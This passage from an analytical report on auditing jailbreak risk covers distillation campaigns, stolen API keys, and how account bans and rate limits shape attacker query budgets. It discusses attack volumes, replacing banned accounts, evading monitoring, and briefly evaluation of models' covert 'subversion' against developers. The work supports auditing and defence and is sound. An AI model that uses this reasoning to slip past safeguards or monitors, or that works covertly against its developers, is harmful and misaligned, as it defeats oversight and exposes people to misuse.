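The US government has since made similar accusations. In a joint advisory issued in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI name six companies and say that they have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The advisory supports the claim that the problem extends beyond Anthropic,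 but its figures are too vague to check Anthropic's counts against. Its dates are also imprecise, since it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, although Anthropic released that model in late September 2025.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. An attacker who used the full speed in the rate-limit table might therefore stand out, and so might an auditor, whose test can consist of thousands of similar prompts from a new account. The agencies also advise providers who suspect distillation to alter their responses subtly. If a provider mistook an audit for distillation and did this, a clean result would apply to the altered responses, not to those ordinary users receive.

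### Queries on stolen accounts

Some attackers send queries at other customers' expense by stealing their API keys, the codes that identify paying customers to a service. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an autumn 2026 report by Google's threat researchers, in which one group with stolen keys quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges on its victims' accounts.

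At about 3 cents for a short query to Fable 5.2, $100,000 would buy roughly 3.3 million queries, enough for 10,000 tries at each of about 330 harmful requests. But Google reported a bill, not a query count, and long responses or other services could account for much of the bill. According to TechRadar, Google also found operators who pool stolen access and resell it, so an attacker who wants a few thousand queries may be able to buy access instead of stealing it.

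Stolen keys also complicate enforcement, because the suspicious queries appear on a real customer's account, possibly one with high rate limits and a long record of normal use. Closing the account stops the attacker but cuts off the customer.

### Whether the volumes carry over to jailbreaking

Distillation queries mostly look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for a careful, well-reasoned data analysis. A single copy looks like normal work, and the campaign becomes visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. A request for weapon instructions, however, can look suspicious the first time someone sends it. A filter that reads each exchange, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do, can flag it at once, and the flag may count against the account. An attacker with 24,000 accounts may therefore get far fewer than 16 million attempts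 at a jailbreak.

Two episodes in the September report are closer to jailbreaking than the rest. In one, a company sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its internal reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden. The vast majority failed, but the company kept trying and used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. At the earlier ratio of 58 audit queries per attacker query, an auditor would need about 700,000 clean queries to show that an attacker with 12,000 independent tries has at most a 5% chance of success.

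In the other episode, Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model. Fable has stronger safeguards against cyber misuse than Anthropic's other widely available models, and Anthropic says these safeguards degraded the attack until Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Zhipu had plenty of accounts and had sent millions of other queries, so it probably didn't give up for lack of queries. Strong safeguards on a topic can apparently stop an attacker with a very large query budget, although this attacker had easier targets available.

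### The cost of a flagged query

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) examines how an attacker's budget changes when some queries to an image classifier carry a greater penalty than others. Its example is someone trying to get explicit images past a social network's automatic detector. An account on X, formerly Twitter, can post up to 2,400 times a day, but the paper estimates that X suspends an account after about five to ten violations. In standard attacks of this kind, the detector flags about half the images, so an account allowed ten violations would last for about 20 posts, less than 1% of its daily allowance.

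Salmani and colleagues therefore replace the number of queries with a total cost:

total cost = c × flagged queries + other queries

Here c is the number of ordinary queries that use up as much of the attacker's budget as one flagged query. Earlier work mostly set c to 1, which treats all queries alike. A newer group of "stealthy" attacks in effect set c to infinity, avoiding flags no matter how many ordinary queries that took. In the X example, an account lasts for ten flagged posts or, if the attacker replaces it on reaching the daily limit, 2,400 ordinary ones, which would make c about 240.

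Attackers who focus only on avoiding flags waste accounts. Some stealthy attacks send about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries use up ten accounts, but the ordinary ones use up about 400. Salmani and colleagues reduced the total cost by up to 40% in some settings by balancing the two kinds of query. This is a reason for providers to combine bans with rate limits. Bans push attackers towards methods that cause fewer flags but can take many more queries, and rate limits make those extra queries expensive.

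The experiments used image classifiers, and an attack on a language model will have a different mix of flagged and ordinary queries. The formula still applies if the attacker knows roughly what a flagged query costs.

### If ten flags close an account

Suppose that an attacker has 24,000 accounts, as in the February campaigns, and the provider closes each one at its tenth flagged query. The attacker then gets 240,000 flagged queries in total. If monitoring flags every attempt, those 240,000 are the whole budget, or 1.5% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. If monitoring misses some attempts, each account lasts longer:

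| Share of attempts flagged | Average attempts per account | Attempts on 24,000 accounts | Auditor's clean queries at 58 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 240,000 | 14 million |
| 50% | 20 | 480,000 | 28 million |
| 10% | 100 | 2.4 million | 140 million |
| 1.5% | 667 | 16 million | 934 million |

The last column again assumes that both sides draw their queries from the same distribution. Monitoring that flags every attempt reduces the number of queries the auditor needs by a factor of 67 compared with the last row. To claim that reduction, the auditor would need to know what share of attempts the provider flags, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

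Bans work best against attacks that need many tries. If every attempt were flagged, 10,000 best-of-N tries at one request would use up 1,000 accounts, so 24,000 accounts would be enough for only 24 requests. At 100 tries per request, they would be enough for 2,400.

An attack that needs few queries is much harder to stop by banning flagged accounts. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's filter blocked 40% of queries from the full version of He and colleagues' ReCode attack and 15% from the simpler one. If each block counted as a flag, an account would last for an average of 25 queries with the full version and 67 with the simpler one. The simpler version succeeded on 57% of requests within 20 queries each, so an attacker using it could try about three requests per account and expect one or two to succeed before the ban.

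Those were general harmful requests, and defences against requests about weapons are stronger. Bounty participants sent 198,000 queries to find one high-risk vulnerability in the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++. The filters refused more than 5% of each participant's queries, or at least 9,900 overall. Under the ten-flag rule, participants would have used up at least 990 accounts if each refusal counted as a flag, and 19,800 if every query did. The organisations in Anthropic's reports could obtain either number of accounts, but one person working alone would find it difficult.

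Attackers can replace banned accounts, however, so they are not limited to 24,000. Anthropic writes that when it bans an account, a new one takes its place, and that a single reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. After Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A provider can also ban accounts sooner than the ten-flag rule assumes. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against them together. If flags on a few accounts expose the whole network, the attacker loses the other accounts before each has drawn ten flags, and gets fewer than 240,000 attempts.

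### Evidence that defences reduce the volume

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying, more specifically, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". These tokens are the text of the model's internal reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model.

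A distiller could send as many queries as before but get less useful text from each, so a fall in reasoning tokens doesn't necessarily mean a fall in queries. Some of the safeguards Anthropic described in September have this effect. For example, Claude summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes a stolen transcript less useful to a distiller. These measures do little against someone seeking a harmful answer, who wants the response itself. Other safeguards, such as identity checks for suspicious accounts and bans on whole networks, would restrict both kinds of attacker, but the October figures don't separate the safeguards' effects.

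The estimate is also Anthropic's own, and it covers only distillation that Anthropic detects. If some distillers changed their methods and avoided detection, the measured fall would be larger than the real one.

Even if the number of exchanges really fell by 90%, distillers might still have enough. A tenth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic counted for all three companies in February. Anthropic's research found that developers can gain significant capabilities from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

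Libon and colleagues show how much a defence's measured effectiveness depends on what the attacker can do. They tested a method that alters a teacher model's responses to make them worse material for training a student model. The original test assumed an attacker who sends each of 5,231 mathematics prompts once and trains on the raw responses. Under those conditions, the method lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. When Libon and colleagues cleaned up the responses before training, without sending extra queries, the student did significantly better than the original results had suggested. Anthropic's defences are different, but an estimate of how much data distillers lost also doesn't measure how good a model they can still train on the rest.

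### Models without a provider

None of these limits apply to a model that people can download and run on their own hardware. Anthropic warns that models copied through distillation are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the risk grows if their developers release them openly. In its September report, it adds that a distilled model can help users reach dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. An auditor of the original service could review all of those exchanges without finding a harmful response.

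Large query budgets are already routine on downloadable models. Angell and colleagues repeatedly sampled five open models and collected 15.65 million responses in all, close to the total that Anthropic counted for three companies and 24,000 accounts in February.

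## Records of auditors' access: queries, money and data

Auditors of commercial services must pay for each query and usually depend on the provider's permission. A short query with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 2.4 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's November 2026 list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

### What a clean result costs

| Limit on p | Clean queries at 95% | Cost of the queries | Time at 1,000 queries a minute |
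|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $720 | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $7,200 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3.0 million | $72,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | $720,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | $7.2 million | 7 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3.0 billion | $72 million | nearly 6 years |

The smallest of these bounds are too expensive for auditors, but those near one in a million are not. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A bound of one in a billion for one version of one model would cost slightly more than that, and a bound of one in a million would cost about 0.1% of it.

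Longer responses raise the price quickly. If a model reasons at length and produces 5,000 output tokens per query, each query costs 20.4 cents and three million cost about $612,000. Using Fable 5.2 as the judge as well would add about 1.2 cents per query, or $36,000 for three million, if it read 1,500 tokens of instructions, prompt and response and gave a one-word answer. With one false alarm per 1,000 responses, people would have 3,000 wrongly flagged responses to read, which would take 50 hours at a minute each.

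An attacker pays the same prices as an auditor but makes far fewer queries. Ten thousand attempts cost $240. To bound such an attacker's chance of success at 5%, an auditor needs 584,000 queries with no successful attack, which cost about $14,000. Bounding the success rate at 1 in 10,000 separately for each of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts would cost about $650,000.

### Researchers who risk a ban

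Outside researchers usually work under the same terms of service as other customers. Those terms generally forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so the queries an audit needs can get a researcher banned. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly for this reason. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that its model reproduced images from films, and banned him again when he opened a new account. A researcher who asks for weapon instructions has more reason to expect a ban than Southen, whose work concerned copyright.

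A provider that closes each account at its tenth flagged query would close 300 accounts during an auditor's test of 300,000 queries if it flagged 1% of them. If it flagged all of them, it would close 30,000 accounts, far more than a university could open.

Account bans can also distort an audit's results. A researcher who wants to avoid a ban may leave out the prompts most likely to be flagged, which are often the ones most likely to get a harmful response. A test that finds no harmful responses then applies only to the milder prompts that remain.

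In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that fear of suspension or a lawsuit discourages good-faith safety research. They want AI companies to promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, for research that follows disclosure rules. Companies worry that attackers would pose as researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, or that companies could review suspensions through a transparent appeals process. They consider the companies' own researcher-access programmes a poor substitute, because a company that chooses its testers can favour friendly ones.

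A second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), concerns what happens after someone finds a flaw. It calls for standard reports, disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and legally protect the people who report them, and a way to send a report to every provider the flaw may affect. Sharing reports this way matters for jailbreaks because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

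A safe harbour would protect researchers from account bans, but they would still have to pay for queries and stay within rate limits. It would also make their accounts worth stealing, since a thief could send harmful requests without the usual suspension. Such theft is a realistic risk. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

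### What the EU code promises

Some providers have accepted part of the safe-harbour idea in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, but Meta refused.

For models that could pose risks on a large scale, the code's signatories commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. They also commit to giving access to the model's reasoning text, where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones that a company has already shown to be safe enough. The protection from retaliation covers only evaluators whom the company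 accepts, so a researcher working without an agreement can still lose an account.

For formal model evaluations, the code calls for a computing budget that allows long, parallel and repeated runs, but it does not set a number of queries, so a company could describe either 10,000 free queries or three million as adequate. After a clean result, an evaluator could put p below about 1 in 3,300 with the smaller allowance and below one in a million with the larger.

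### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who sign a contract with a developer get more access than ordinary customers. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. For a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning text, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

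Later in 2026, two of these companies let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

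| Evaluator | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories but cannot block publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
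| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms for METR exclude customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Without customer data, METR can't draw prompts from real traffic, so it can't measure the average p over ordinary use unless Anthropic runs that test for it. Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access. At the lowest of its three tiers, Anthropic chooses what an evaluator sees and has to approve publication.

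In OpenAI's assessments, Apollo Research will look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developers or their controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, including that strong tests do not elicit subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. Because both claims rest on finding no subversion, their strength depends on how many independent tests or records Apollo examines and how often its judge would miss an attempt. METR's first OpenAI assessment covers one large training run. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That kind of access could support the rare-event methods that need activations, but Goodfire will use it for a different purpose. None of these assessments measures how often customers get harmful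 responses.

These teams would have the time and money to run large tests. OpenAI pays for the computing in Transluce's pilot, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which gives no limit on queries. At 1,000 queries a minute, a team could send about 60 million in six weeks, and a clean result would put p below one in 20 million. Transluce plans to use the time to review OpenAI's internal tests instead. This may be the better use of privileged access, because an outsider with enough money can send millions of queries but can't inspect those tests.

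Critics object mainly to what the assessors cannot see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that the scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

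Restrictions on publication limit what readers can check. METR's first major report under the new Anthropic terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A statistical bound should be easier to publish, since it needs only the number of queries, the number of harmful responses, the source of the prompts and the judge's error rates. If a company redacted any of these, readers could not recalculate the bound.

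Both companies let evaluators describe the limits of their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. Transluce will report which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined. Its reports could show whether auditors get the queries and data they ask for.

Internal records can also change an evaluator's view in ways that more queries would not. METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, which it did not use. According to 春夏冬, METR concluded from unpublished examples of worrying behaviour and of the monitors' responses that the monitoring was weaker than public information suggested. That monitoring covers AI agents inside the company, not customers' accounts, but an auditor would need similar records to learn what share of outside attackers' queries a provider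 flags.

The developers still supply much of the money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, but Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate its models. Anthropic and Accenture are each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That money covers staff and methods as well as queries, but the $72,000 for a bound of one in a million is trivial by comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see, and no settled system for funding them.

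### What a provider can learn from its logs

A provider can also search past conversations, which cost nothing extra to generate and come from real users, including attackers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported scanning about 481 million transcripts for incidents, with a model reviewing 9.2 million (1.9%) of them. An earlier, narrower scan had missed an incident, so a count based on it would have been too low.

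If a perfect judge read all 481 million transcripts and found no incidents, the provider would know that none had occurred in that traffic, which no sample could establish. It could also conclude with 95% confidence that the incident rate in similar future traffic would be below about one in 160 million transcripts.

Reviewing a selected 1.9% supports the same conclusion only if the selection catches every incident. The provider can check this by reading a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts. If 300,000 sampled transcripts contained no incidents, it could put the rate among the 472 million below 1 in 100,000, which still allows up to about 4,700 incidents. If there were only one incident, the provider would have to read about 448 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding it. A better test is to add transcripts of known incidents and count how many the selection picks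 out, although this reveals little about kinds of incident nobody has thought of.

Reading every transcript is expensive even for the provider. If transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens, having Fable 5.2 read 9.2 million of them would cost about $740,000 at list prices, and having it read all 481 million would cost about $38 million. A provider pays less than list price to run its own model and can use a cheaper one, but a cheaper model may miss more.

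Logs are good evidence about the average p but not about the worst case, because they can't include a jailbreak that nobody has tried. If the logs contain no universal jailbreak, the provider can't judge how much that shows without knowing how many capable people looked for one, which it usually doesn't know. The logs may also be incomplete, because some business customers' contracts forbid the provider from keeping their conversations.

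Outsiders have seen only a little of this data. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR study Claude conversations. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. If a group found no cases of some behaviour in a random sample of that size, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate would be 1.2 in 100,000 conversations. But the samples left out business plans and the API, which an automated attacker would probably use.

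Anthropic kept the raw conversations on its own servers and gave the researchers only findings drawn from them. It could review their work for issues such as privacy, confidential information and accuracy, but the researchers were free to publish inconvenient results. Because they could not read the conversations, they could not directly discard a judge's false alarms or look for harmful responses it had missed.

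### How long a bound lasts

A bound applies to the version of the system that the auditor tested. If the provider later replaces the model, retrains a filter or edits the system prompt, p can change. Changing only the system prompt made the best-of-N attack on Cygnet succeed far more often.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 21% of them directly in March and 5% in June. With a known jailbreak added, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5's rate on the plain questions rose from 2% to 8%, though a difference that small could be chance. An auditor who had bounded p for the March version of either model would have had no valid bound for the June version.

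Tests before release face the same difficulty. A clean result on an early checkpoint does not cover the released model if training continued afterwards. Testing only the final checkpoint avoids this, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that it comes too late for risks that arise while the company uses the model internally. For AI agents, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, warned that testing only the model may miss the effect of the surrounding software, EconoTimes reports.

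Repeated audits multiply the cost. If a provider updates a service every month, establishing a new bound of one in a million after each update costs about $860,000 a year in queries. Reusing the old evidence saves nothing if the auditor has to sample to show how much an update changed. If the update changes the outcome of at most a share d of queries, the new p is at most the old bound plus d. To keep the bound near one in a million, d must be about that small too, and showing this by sampling takes millions of queries.

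The provider has an advantage here because it knows when it changed something. At a billion queries a day, it also collects three million responses from a new version in just over four minutes. It could therefore renew a bound on the average p soon after each release, but it would have to judge those responses, and customers would already have received any harmful ones.

### Detecting a change from outside

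An outside auditor may not know that a version has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a check for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects responses to the same prompts from a service and from a reference copy of the model, then tests statistically whether both sets come from the same distribution. With an average of ten responses per prompt, their best test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations they tried. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 of which gave responses that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

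For a closed model, an auditor could save responses at the time of the audit and use them as the reference. A check with 25 prompts would take 250 queries and cost about $6 at Fable 5.2's prices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a cheaper check that requests a single output token and compares the probabilities the service reports for it. This check detected changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it works only on services that report these probabilities.

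Frequent checks need a strict threshold. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor who checked a service every day would get about 18 false alarms a year and might pay for unnecessary new audits.

An auditor who detects a change knows that the old bound may no longer hold, but finding no change does not show that it still does. If an update affected one response in 10,000, a check with 250 queries would have only about a 2.5% chance of including an affected response, yet that update could raise p from one in a million to one in 10,000. Changes to a filter are especially easy to miss because ordinary prompts never trigger it. To notice them, the auditor has to send prompts close to what the filter blocks, and a provider may close the auditor's account for doing so.
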